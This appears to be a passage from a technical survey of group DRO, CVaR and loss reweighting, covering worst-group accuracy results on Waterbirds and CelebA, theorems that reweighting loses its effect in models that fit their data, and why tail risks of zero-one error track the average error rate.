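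Standard group DRO raised the F1 score for the codes from 79.2 to 80.0 in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. F1 combines precision with the share of correct labels that the model finds. In three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, group DRO lowered the score by 1.7 to 2.1 points. Fodeh and colleagues suspect that the weights react too strongly to single batches, many of which contain only a few of the groups. Their version averages each group's loss over time and gives extra weight, up to a limit, only to groups that remain hard.

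They claim that this version improves on ordinary fine-tuning at all four model sizes, but in their tables the smallest model has an F1 score of 77.8, against 77.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. These scores also pool all the groups, so they do not measure worst-group performance. Their result for weight decay, a close relative of the ℓ2 penalty, is more relevant to the case for regularisation. Stronger weight decay improved validation loss in all nine groups, and the range of group losses went from about 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

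### Missing or inexact group labels

One objection is that somebody has to label the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested how exact the labels need to be by repeating the CelebA experiment without the gender labels. They grouped the pictures by hair colour, by whether the person wore lipstick, and by four irrelevant attributes such as smiling and glasses, which produced 64 groups. With the strong penalty, group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it used the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.

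A small set of labels may also be enough. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use such a set to train a second network that estimates the probability Q_ig that example i belongs to group g. They then replace the group's average loss by

Σᵢ Q_ig ℓᵢ / Σᵢ Q_ig,

so that an ambiguous picture counts partly towards several groups. With group labels for only 988 CelebA pictures, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4%. Group DRO reached 88.7% with labels for all 182,637 training and validation pictures. On Waterbirds, with labels for 5% of the validation set, the method reached 89.2% and fully labelled group DRO 90.7%. Differences of this size are close to the variation between runs.

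Ghosal and Li also list results from earlier work for CVaR training that used group labels only to tune settings on a validation set. Its worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. In these comparisons, using a few hundred group labels to shape the training weights helped more than using thousands only for tuning.

Tuning can be difficult when the minority group is very small. Sagawa and colleagues concede that tuning on Waterbirds would have been harder and noisier without its balanced validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and four other methods on scarce image data. The misleading correlation also held in the validation set, which left too few minority examples there to choose settings reliably.

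They also tried to find the groups automatically, by clustering maps of the picture regions that influenced the model's decisions. This worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. The method with the most consistent results, which Bender had helped to develop, adds altered pictures to the training data. It needs no group labels, but a human expert or an unbiased model has to judge them.

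### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions but assumes that each group has the same distribution in training and testing. This assumption is risky for a minority group with 56 training examples. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) therefore lets the adversary change the examples within a group as well as the group weights.

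Reweighting alone cannot do this, because it can only emphasise examples that are already in the data. Jo and colleagues instead let the adversary move each example's features, meaning the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The label stays the same, and the features of an example in group g can move by a distance of at most

ε_g = ε/√n_g.

The limit ε_g on how far an example's features can be moved is larger for smaller groups. On Waterbirds, the limit for waterbirds on land is about eight times that for landbirds on land. Each training step moves an example's features in the direction that raises its loss fastest, up to the limit, then uses the raised loss to update the group weights and the model. When ε_g is small, the raised loss is approximately the original loss plus ε_g times the size of the loss gradient with respect to the features. Training therefore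 penalises models whose loss on a small group would change sharply if the features changed a little.

Jo and colleagues chose ε without seeing the test data. They arranged each group's training examples along a line by similarity, held out the fifth at one end and then the fifth at the other, and picked the ε with the highest minority accuracy on the held-out examples.

They tested the method on three datasets, each with an artificial shift in one minority group between training and testing. CMNIST consists of red and green handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label during training. The digits in its minority group were upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and all wore glasses in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy,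 averaged over three runs.

| Test bed | Group DRO, no shift | Group DRO, shift | Hierarchical method, no shift | Hierarchical method, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 73.6% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 94.1% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

The Waterbirds figures are higher than in the earlier experiments because Jo and colleagues corrected the labels of three landbird species that the original dataset classes as waterbirds.

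The two methods performed almost equally well without a shift. The hierarchical method did better on all three datasets when there was one, although group DRO's CMNIST results varied by about eight percentage points between runs. Jo and colleagues designed these shifts to expose the weakness their method addresses, so we can infer little from the size of its advantage about how often such shifts occur in practice. A version that moved the features without reweighting the groups, using a single limit for all the data, did much worse on Waterbirds and CelebA at every limit they tried. The full method recovered only 12 of the 30 points that group DRO lost on CelebA.

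## The case that reweighting changes little in models that fit their data

Once a model fits every training example perfectly, its reweighted loss is zero whatever the weights. A model with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the data in many ways, and the weighted loss is zero for all of them. The solution that training reaches depends on the training procedure's implicit bias, which is its tendency to end at some solutions rather than others. Sceptics of reweighting argue that the weights also have little or no influence on which solution training reaches.

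### Weights that wear off

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. The effect faded over 1,000 passes through the data, and for most ratios the final share was indistinguishable from an unweighted network's.

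The differently weighted networks also tended to give individual images the same label. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings led to the same label for a test image, while networks with the same loss weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The comparison is slightly uneven because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine networks for each weighting, which removes some of the random variation. Still, the loss weights seem to have mattered no more than the starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not restore the loss weights' influence, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

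The effect of reweighting disappeared slowly when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases. The models with the strongest weighting needed over 100 passes through the training data to settle, whereas practitioners typically stop after three or four.

An ℓ2 penalty preserved some of the loss weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. A residual network also remained sensitive to the loss weights when it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Byrd and Lipton object to relying on an ℓ2 penalty to preserve this influence, because the effect of the loss weights then depends on a seemingly unrelated setting that nobody knows how to choose.

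### Why the largest margin wins

Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its parameters. For a linear classifier with parameters θ and labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, define the margin of example i as

mᵢ = yᵢ⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ / ‖θ‖.

This is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, and it is positive when the classifier is right. For confident predictions, the loss is close to exp(−‖θ‖mᵢ). Giving the example a weight qᵢ turns this into

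qᵢ exp(−‖θ‖mᵢ) = exp(−‖θ‖(mᵢ − log qᵢ/‖θ‖)).

Multiplying an example's weight by 100 is therefore equivalent to reducing its margin by 4.6/‖θ‖. As training continues, ‖θ‖ grows without limit and this reduction shrinks toward zero. The examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the loss, and the model approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. That classifier depends on the positions of the examples but not on their weights.

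Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove this for linear classifiers with fixed weights that are neither zero nor unlimited. After t training steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

(log n + KL(p*‖q) + M) / (γ* log t),

where γ* is the largest achievable margin and M limits the size of the weights. The weights p* belong to the maximum-margin solution and are positive only for the examples that determine the boundary. Putting more weight on examples near the boundary can bring q closer to p* and speed up training, but the limit stays the same. The logarithm makes convergence very slow. To halve the bound, training must square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

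If no linear classifier separates the classes, the loss weights affect the final boundary. Xu and colleagues prove that when a neural network can separate the classes, its smallest margin approaches the maximum as the ℓ2 penalty shrinks to zero, for any bounded loss weights. The proof covers networks that have no bias terms and whose units behave like rectified linear units. It does not show that the loss weights are irrelevant, because two networks can have the same smallest margin and still classify new data differently.

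### Generalised reweighting

Methods such as CVaR and group DRO change the weights during training, so a theorem about fixed weights does not apply to them. Zhai and colleagues therefore define generalised reweighting as any procedure that, at each step t, assigns weights qᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ that sum to one and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The definition covers ERM, importance weighting and most forms of DRO.

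Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model ⟨θ, x⟩ and half the squared error, ½(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ)². With learning rate η, each step is

θ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − η Σ qᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ (⟨θ⁽ᵗ⁾, xᵢ⟩ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The proof has three parts:

1. Every step adds a combination of the inputs x₁, …, xₙ to the parameters. The weights change the coefficients, but the total change θ⁽ᵗ⁾ − θ⁽⁰⁾ always stays in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such combinations.
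2. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one θ* that differs from θ⁽⁰⁾ by an element of this span fits all the data. Writing θ* = θ⁽⁰⁾ + Σ cⱼxⱼ turns the n conditions ⟨θ*, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ into n equations for the n coefficients cⱼ, and linear independence guarantees a single solution.
3. If the training loss goes to zero, the predictions on the training inputs approach those of θ*. Within the span, parameters that give nearly the same predictions on all these inputs must be close to each other, so θ⁽ᵗ⁾ approaches θ*.

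The theorem requires only that the inputs are linearly independent and that the average training loss goes to zero. A second theorem guarantees that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small enough and each example's weight converges to a positive number.

### An example with two data points

Suppose training starts from θ = 0 on two points, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with target −1. Every combination ax₁ + bx₂ equals (a, b, a + b), and its predictions are 2a + b and a + 2b. Setting these to 1 and −1 gives a = 1 and b = −1, so the only solution that training can reach is (1, −1, 0). Other parameters, such as (0, −2, 1), also fit both points, but training cannot reach them because they lie outside the span of x₁ and x₂. Any weights with positive limits lead to (1, −1, 0) if the learning rate is small enough.

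A ridge penalty (μ/2)‖θ‖² changes this because training now balances errors on the data against the size of the parameters. For fixed weights, the predictions f on the two points satisfy (I + KQ/μ)f = (KQ/μ)y, where Q has the weights on its diagonal and K contains the inner products of the inputs, with 2 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. The table compares these predictions with those of models trained without a penalty, including one stopped after 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. The targets are 1 and −1.

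| Training | Equal weights | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained to the end | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Penalty μ = 0.001 | 0.998, −0.998 | 0.999, −0.990 |
| Penalty μ = 1 | 0.33, −0.33 | 0.60, 0.13 |
| No penalty, stopped after 200 steps | 0.63, −0.63 | 0.91, 0.11 |

With a penalty of μ = 1, equal weights give predictions of 1/3 and −1/3, which both have the right sign. The unequal weights improve the prediction for the first point but give the lower-weighted second point a prediction with the wrong sign. Stopping early has a similar effect. A penalty of 0.001 makes almost no difference because the model still fits both points closely.

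### How small a penalty is too small

Zhai and colleagues study penalties on the distance from the starting point, (μ/2)‖θ − θ⁽⁰⁾‖², which also keep the parameters within the span. For a linear model whose average training loss is below ε, the distance to θ* is therefore at most √(2nε)/s, where s is the smallest singular value of the matrix of inputs. A penalised model can differ from the unpenalised ERM solution only by an amount of order √ε, so the penalty must raise the training loss about a hundredfold to allow a difference ten times as large. The bound is weak if s is tiny, which happens when some inputs are almost combinations of others.

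### Wide networks and classification

Zhai and colleagues extend the argument to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Near the starting parameters, the network's output is approximately

f(x; θ⁽⁰⁾) + ⟨θ − θ⁽⁰⁾, ∇f(x; θ⁽⁰⁾)⟩.

This is linear in θ, with the gradient ∇f(x; θ⁽⁰⁾) in place of the input. In a wide enough network, each parameter moves so little that the approximation holds throughout training. Their theorem for squared loss assumes that:

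- the network is fully connected, and the width of its hidden layers grows towards infinity;
- the activation function and its slope both change at a limited rate, which excludes rectified linear units;
- the weights of the output layer start at zero;
- the gradients at the training examples are linearly independent, and the limiting matrix of their inner products has no zero eigenvalue;
- the learning rate is small and training continues indefinitely;
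- the weight of every example converges to a positive number.

Under these conditions, the reweighted network and the ERM network, started from the same parameters, give almost the same output for any test input of length at most one. The bound on the difference shrinks as width^(−1/4), so halving the bound requires a network 16 times as wide. With an ℓ2 penalty and a training loss below ε, the difference is again of order √ε, plus the same width term. The penalised result holds without the condition on the example weights.

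For the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, the unpenalised result covers only linear models. If the inputs are linearly independent, the learning rate is small and each example's weight converges to a positive number, the direction of the parameters converges to the maximum-margin direction. The proof does not extend to wide networks, because the parameters grow without limit and eventually move too far for the linear approximation to hold.

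An ℓ2 penalty keeps the parameters finite, so Zhai and colleagues prove a weaker result for penalised wide networks. If the training loss is below ε, the network agrees with the maximum-margin version of its linear approximation on every test input where that version's output exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/√(−log 2ε). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this threshold by only about a third, so the guarantee may not cover many inputs near the decision boundary, where reweighting would be most likely to change the prediction.

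### Where CVaR fits in

Unpenalised CVaR gives zero weight to examples outside the tail, so its weights cannot all have positive limits if the tail leaves out at least one example at every step. With the extremile at r = 2, every weight is at least 1/n², but the weights may keep changing as examples trade ranks. With a fixed KL or chi-squared penalty, the weights approach uniform as the losses approach zero, so they all have positive limits when the model fits its data. The same is true of group DRO's weights under squared loss if the losses shrink fast enough that their sum over all steps is finite, because each group's weight depends on that sum.

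Giving a point zero weight at some steps does not necessarily change the solution that training reaches. In the two-point example, CVaR with α = 1/2 trains only on whichever point has the higher loss. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step fits one point exactly and leaves an error on the other, and this error halves at every step from the second on. The weights keep switching between 0 and 1, but training still ends at (1, −1, 0), because the theorem for squared loss requires only that the training loss go to zero. If the first point is permanently removed, training instead leads to (0, −0.5, −0.5), which predicts −0.5 for that point instead of 1.

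The theorem does not cover training with unpenalised CVaR on the logistic loss, but a simple argument describes its minimisers. Every spectral risk lies between the mean loss and the largest loss, and the largest loss is at most n times the mean. A linear classifier that minimises a spectral risk with ‖θ‖ limited to R therefore has a smallest margin within about (log n)/R of the maximum. As R grows, the minimisers of every spectral risk approach the same maximum-margin direction, though this doesn't prove that training converges to it.

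### Six handwritten digits

Zhai and colleagues checked their theorems on six MNIST images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. They trained a linear model with 784 parameters using ERM, importance weighting and group DRO. Under squared loss, all three training losses went to zero and all three models converged to the same parameters. The same happened with an ℓ2 penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the training losses stayed above zero and the models remained different.

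The logistic loss was harder to test. After up to ten million passes, the ERM loss had become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, so training stopped. At that point, the directions of the ERM model and the two reweighted models still differed by about 0.06. The experiment confirmed the mathematics in the simplest case, but it did not measure accuracy on new data, so it provides no evidence about performance on the worst-off groups.

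### Model size and the worst group

Even if reweighting and ERM lead to the same model, that model could still perform well on every group. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They gave every group the same total weight and varied the size of the model. On CelebA they trained residual networks with widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they passed image features from a fixed, pre-trained network through 1 to 10,000 random units and trained a logistic regression on the outputs. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

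| Test bed | Reweighted model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 87.6% | 74.4% |
| CelebA | Large enough to fit all the data | 100% | falls below 40% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random units | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | Large enough to fit all the data | 100% | 57.6% at best |

Larger models had higher average test accuracy in both cases but lower worst-group accuracy. With ERM, worst-group accuracy was below 50% on CelebA and about 56% on Waterbirds, whatever the model's size. Reweighting therefore helped the small models considerably and the large ones hardly at all, which is consistent with the theorems.

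Sagawa and colleagues explain the failure by how many examples a model has to memorise, that is, fit through random details that don't help with other examples. A model that classifies birds by the background must memorise the minority of pictures where the background is misleading, while one that uses the bird itself must memorise every picture where the bird is hard to recognise. If training favours the solution with less memorisation, the model may end up relying on the background.

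The test used synthetic data with 3,000 examples, 10% of them in minority groups. Each example has 100 noisy measurements of its label and 100 of a misleading attribute. Averaging the measurements gives the wrong label for about 16% of examples but almost never gives the wrong attribute. A model that relies on the label measurements therefore has to memorise about 480 examples, while one that relies on the attribute has to memorise only the 300 minority examples. If the minority groups instead make up half of the data, a model that relies on the attribute has to memorise 1,500 examples, so relying on the label measurements requires less memorisation.

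The results were consistent with this rough count. At 10%, large models did worse than small ones on the worst group, with a test error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. The large models did better than all the small ones when the groups were equal in size, and they also did better when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the misleading features with noise.

A theorem makes the argument precise for a linear classifier with one feature for the label, one misleading feature and many noise features that it can use to memorise examples. Finding the maximum-margin classifier means finding the smallest parameters that give every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. The squared size of these parameters need only grow with the number of minority examples if the solution relies on the misleading feature, but it grows with the size of the whole dataset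 if the solution relies on the label feature. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. But the theorem requires minority groups with less than 0.05% of the data and a very precise misleading feature, so it proves that such failures can happen, not that they are common.

Randomly removing majority examples until all groups were the same size had a very different effect from reweighting, raising a large network's worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 84.9%. Removal changes which examples the model must fit, so it can change the solution even when positive weights cannot.

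### Stopping early and regularising strongly

However, practitioners can stop training before the weights lose their influence. In the two-point example, the model with unequal weights predicts the wrong sign for the second point until about step 275, long after its prediction for the first point is nearly correct. Byrd and Lipton's BERT experiment indicates that ordinary fine-tuning can also end while the weights still matter. Early stopping accounted for some of group DRO's best results in the earlier experiments.

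Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping can help on easy tasks, but cite benchmarks of real-world shifts in which reweighting still did not significantly improve on ERM. Their theorems assume that training continues indefinitely, so they cannot explain those failures. If reweighting fails in a model that was stopped early, the failure must have another cause, such as the choice of weights or a shift that reweighting cannot correct.

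The theorems also do not cover strongly regularised models. When Sagawa and colleagues raised the ℓ2 penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA, the large reweighted networks no longer fitted all the training data and did much better on the worst group. But average accuracy fell, and the best worst-group result still came from a small network. These results agree with Zhai and colleagues' claim that a penalty must noticeably worsen the fit before the weights matter, but they also show that the sceptics' result does not rule out gains from reweighting in regularised models.

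### Losses that keep the weights effective

Another reply is to keep fitting the data perfectly but change the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They use a loss that falls as a power of the score z = y f(x) instead:

1/(z − β + 1)^a for z ≥ β, with a > 0.

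Below β, the loss can take any form that keeps it convex, smooth and decreasing. For large scores, weighting this loss by q has the same effect as dividing the margin by q^(1/a). This effect does not shrink as the parameters grow, unlike the 4.6/‖θ‖ above. For linear classifiers that separate the data, Wang and colleagues prove that training approaches the direction that minimises Σ qᵢ/mᵢ^a, so a heavier weight leads to a larger margin.

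However, the right weights differ from the usual ones. Suppose a = 1 and the inputs have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, as they nearly are in very high dimensions. Minimising Σ qᵢ/mᵢ then gives margins proportional to the cube roots of the weights. If the majority class has τ times as many examples as the minority, each minority example needs τ times the margin for the two classes to influence the boundary equally, which requires τ³ times the weight. With an imbalance of 10 to 1, each minority example therefore needs 1,000 times the weight of a majority example, rather than the usual 10 times.

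Wang and colleagues prove a matching result for two clusters with perpendicular centres in high dimensions, where the test set has equal numbers from each cluster. With weights close to τ³, their classifier's test error has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the sample grows if the other quantities stay fixed, while the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least an eighth of the test examples. In experiments with neural networks on CelebA and an imbalanced image dataset, the largest gain in test accuracy they report for their loss over reweighted cross-entropy is 9%.

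Kini, Paraskevas and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail but adjust the score inside the loss. For a class or group g, their loss is

ω_g log(1 + exp(ι_g − Δ_g y f(x))).

Here ω_g is an ordinary weight, ι_g shifts the score and Δ_g multiplies it. For linear models that separate the data, ω_g and ι_g provably have no effect on the limiting direction, while Δ_g changes the ratio of the margins. If Δ is 1 for the majority class and 1/2 for the minority, the minority's margin is twice the majority's.

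The same adjustment can harm the minority early in training. When all scores are zero, the gradient of this loss equals that of ordinary cross-entropy with weights Δ_g, so the minority in this example initially counts only half as much as usual. Kini and colleagues use the additive term ι_g to offset this. With either this method or the power-law loss, a model can fit all its data and still favour a minority. This doesn't contradict the theorems about reweighting, because both methods change the loss itself. Zhai and colleagues themselves recommend both approaches, along with better starting parameters from pre-training.

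### From wide networks to ordinary ones

The parameters of a very wide network barely change during training, so its internal features stay almost the same. Ordinary networks learn new features, and loss weights applied early in training could influence which ones they learn. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that results for very wide, or "lazy", networks may not apply to others.

The earlier group DRO result on Waterbirds may be an exception, because unregularised group DRO did much better than ERM on the worst group although both networks fitted all the training data. The theorems don't rule this out, since the networks had ordinary width and were trained for a limited time with cross-entropy, which converges extremely slowly. Batch normalisation may also have preserved some of the weights' influence, as in Byrd and Lipton's residual network. But group DRO had no such advantage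 on CelebA with the same architecture, so none of these departures from the theory's assumptions reliably makes reweighting work.

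## Whether the tail of the error rate differs from its average

The theorems on interpolation concern models that fit their training data, but another objection to weighting the tail applies to models of any size. A classifier's zero-one losses are all either zero or one, so their average, which is the share of ones, determines their whole distribution, including its tail.

### The tail of a list of mistakes

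Suppose a classifier gets a fraction e of n examples wrong. If e is at most α, the CVaR adversary gives each of the en mistakes the largest permitted weight, 1/(αn), for a total of e/α. The rest of the weight has to go to correct answers, where it adds nothing. If e is larger than α, the mistakes can take all the weight and the total is 1. So

CVaR at α = min(1, e/α).

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) derives this formula and concludes that, among ordinary classifiers, the one with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR.

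The same holds for every spectral risk. The sorted losses are 0 up to the rank 1 − e and 1 above it, which leaves

R_s = ∫ s(t) dt from 1 − e to 1,

the area under the spectrum over the top e of the interval. Since s is never negative, this area cannot shrink when e grows. Since s is also non-decreasing, the area keeps growing until it reaches 1, so two models with different error rates can tie only if both have a risk of 1. A KL penalty on the weights does not help either. It turns the risk into ν log(1 − e + e·exp(1/ν)), which also rises with e.

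| Error rate | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Extremile, r = 2 | KL penalty, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| 8% | 0.80 | 0.154 | 0.129 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.360 | 0.295 |

Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, extends the result to quantiles and several other families of risk. The exceptions he finds are measures that can fall when losses rise. For example, the variance of a zero-one loss with error rate e is e(1 − e), which is the same at 10% and 90%.

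Some surrogate losses behave similarly. According to *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), if non-negative losses are zero on at least a fraction 1 − α of the data, CVaR equals their mean divided by α. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z) for a score z, is zero on confident correct answers, so CVaR and the average rank models the same way when each model is confidently correct on at least a fraction 1 − α of the data.

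### Choosing a model by its mistakes

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that a developer who tunes a model by the tail of its errors ends up with the settings that give the highest accuracy. If every candidate has an error rate above α, they all have a CVaR of 1, so the developer cannot use the tail to choose between them.

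Tuning for accuracy can also undo the reweighting. Holland trained networks on four image datasets, tried ten settings for each of five training objectives, and kept the setting with the highest validation accuracy. For tilted ERM, this selected a tilt of zero, which is plain ERM, in all five trials on all four datasets. Choosing by the tilted risk of the validation mistakes would have selected the same setting.

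Worst-group accuracy depends on which groups the mistakes fall in, so none of this determines it. Suppose model A errs on 5% of the data, and all its mistakes are in a group that makes up 10%. Model B errs on 8% of every group. At α = 0.1, A has a CVaR of 0.5 and B has 0.8, and every other spectral risk of the mistakes is also lower for A or equal for both. But A's worst-group error is 50%, compared with 8% for B.

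CVaR is still an upper bound on the error of any group with at least a tenth of the data. When the loss counts mistakes, the bound is e/α, the error rate that a group with exactly a tenth of the data would have if every mistake fell on it. This bound is exact for A and ten times too high for B. ERM therefore minimises the upper bound, but this does not guarantee the best worst-group accuracy.

Named groups avoid the problem because a group's error rate can be any fraction, so the error rates of several groups do have a tail. Even class labels can serve as the groups. Yang and colleagues found that selecting models by worst-class accuracy was surprisingly effective when other group labels were missing.

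### What happens with surrogate losses

Training uses a surrogate loss, and the tail of that loss does carry information that its average doesn't. Hu and colleagues argue that the difference often disappears anyway. They study adversaries whose weights qᵢ must stay within a fixed f-divergence of uniform, meaning that (1/n) Σ f(nqᵢ) may not exceed a limit δ, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. The KL and chi-squared divergences are both f-divergences.

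For the zero-one loss, they prove the same equivalence as above. Because f is convex, the adversary can do its best by giving all mistakes one common weight and all correct answers another, so the largest total weight it can put on mistakes depends only on the error rate e. If e grows, the adversary can spread the same total over more mistakes, which brings the weights closer to uniform and leaves room to raise the total further. With a chi-squared limit of δ, the largest total is e + √(δe(1 − e)), capped at 1.

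Their theorem for surrogate losses covers calibrated losses, such as the logistic loss and cross-entropy, for which the function that minimises the expected loss also minimises the error rate. They assume that f is differentiable and that the learner can choose any function and knows the training distribution exactly. Under these assumptions, DRO gives the same decisions as ERM wherever the adversary puts any weight, and at least one DRO solution agrees with ERM everywhere.

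The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 70% of the examples with some input have label 1 and 30% have label 2, but the robust classifier predicts label 2. The adversary must then have given label 2 much more weight per example. But the classifier gets label 1 wrong, so the loss is higher there. Moving weight to label 1 would raise the reweighted loss and also make the weights more even, so the adversary cannot have chosen the worst permitted weights.

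This theorem does not apply to CVaR. If all the data have the 70–30 input above and α is below 0.6, minimising the CVaR of the logistic loss gives each label a probability of exactly one half. Any other probability would raise the loss on one label, and the adversary could move enough weight to that label to increase the CVaR. The decision then depends on how the classifier breaks ties. With KL weights, equal losses get equal weights, so the classifier predicts the more common label. Holland proves a similar theorem for tilted ERM with two classes and excludes CVaR for the related reason that it ignores losses below a threshold.

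### Reweighting as a steeper loss

Another theorem by Hu and colleagues applies to finite data and limited models, including neural networks, as long as the output is a single score. Training can stop where Σ qᵢ∇ℓᵢ(w) = 0, where qᵢ is the adversary's weight on example i. There, the weight depends only on the size of the example's loss and never falls as the loss rises. We can therefore define a new loss whose slope at each score is the old slope times that weight. The new loss's unweighted gradients sum to zero at the same parameters, so plain ERM on it could stop there too. Hu and colleagues call the new loss steeper than the original.

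With a KL penalty and ν = 1, reweighted training on the logistic loss is the same as ERM on a steeper loss, the exponential loss. The logistic loss is ℓ = log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the score in favour of the correct label. Its slope is −exp(−z)/(1 + exp(−z)), and the weight is proportional to exp(ℓ) = 1 + exp(−z). Their product is −exp(−z), which is the slope of the exponential loss exp(−z). With a hard limit on the divergence, the steeper loss depends on the weights at the solution, so it is not known in advance.

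The steeper loss is also calibrated under the mild condition that an example exactly on the decision boundary would get some weight. Hu and colleagues conclude that DRO, like ERM, then targets the best classifier for the training distribution. The condition always holds for KL weights. It fails for CVaR when the training error exceeds α, because the tail then consists entirely of mistakes.

This theorem proves less than it may seem to, because ERM on a steeper loss differs from ERM on the original loss. A model that cannot fit everyone may make different mistakes under the two losses.

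### Where the assumptions fail

With unlimited data and no restriction on the functions it could learn, a model would predict the most likely label for every input. This would also give the lowest possible error on every group that can be identified from the input, leaving little for reweighting to improve. Real models have limited data and can learn only some functions, so reweighting may have more room to help.

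Holland gives an example in which a limited choice of models makes the two objectives conflict. Most of the data lie at two points, and the rest, say 8%, lie at a third, more distant point. Only two classifiers are available, and they always give opposite answers. The first gets only the distant point wrong, so the second gets the other two points wrong.

| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
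| Error rate | 8% | 92% |
| Logistic loss on the 92% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| Logistic loss on the 8% | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| Mean loss | 0.44 | 1.96 |
| CVaR of the loss, α = 0.1 | 3.24 | 2.13 |
| CVaR of the mistakes, α = 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

CVaR training would choose the classifier that is wrong on 92% of the data, because its mistakes are less confident, even though the other classifier has a lower CVaR when the loss is zero-one error. If the distant point is its own group, both classifiers have a worst-group error of 100%. A similar mismatch can occur when an adversary moves examples instead of reweighting them. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that robust training on a surrogate loss can then favor a classifier with nearly maximal robust error over one with none.

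A limited model can also benefit from chi-squared DRO. In Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiment, it reduced mistakes on the minority of typed digits, even though the classifier was linear and regularised, so the theorem about unrestricted functions did not apply.

Hu and colleagues got less favourable results when they trained regularised linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL limit of δ = 0.5. They tested changes in class proportions on all eight datasets and changes in subcategory proportions on four, with 50 random splits each. DRO over single examples had a higher average test error than ERM in all twelve comparisons, from 15.4% against 15.3% on census data to 28.0% against 17.5% on letter recognition. By the equivalence, it therefore also had a higher worst-case error rate, which robust training is supposed to lower. DRO did have the lowest worst-case cross-entropy loss, so the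 optimisation had worked, but it did not reduce the error rate.

The same theorem is less of a problem in regression, because models are commonly trained and tested on the same loss, and that loss can take many values. A model that is always off by 1 and a model that is off by 10 in a tenth of cases and exact otherwise have the same mean absolute error, but their CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 1 and 10. A steeper loss then improves the quantity users care about, but also makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

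### Restricting the shift to named categories

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that the adversary can weight every example separately. They propose sorting the training data into categories and letting the adversary change only the proportions of these categories. The categories might be classes, subtypes of a class, or the times and places of data collection. This is close to group DRO, except that the divergence limit stops the adversary from putting all the weight on a small category.

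For a moderate chi-squared limit, the worst-case error rate becomes

overall error rate + √δ × standard deviation of the error rate across categories,

where each category counts in proportion to its size. The table applies this to models A and B, with the minority and the majority as the two categories.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 8% |
| Worst case over examples, δ = 0.5 | 20.4% | 27.2% |
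| Worst case over categories, δ = 0.5 | 15.6% | 8.0% |
| Worst-group error | 50% | 8% |

With the same limit on divergence, naming the categories reverses the ranking and brings it into line with worst-group error.

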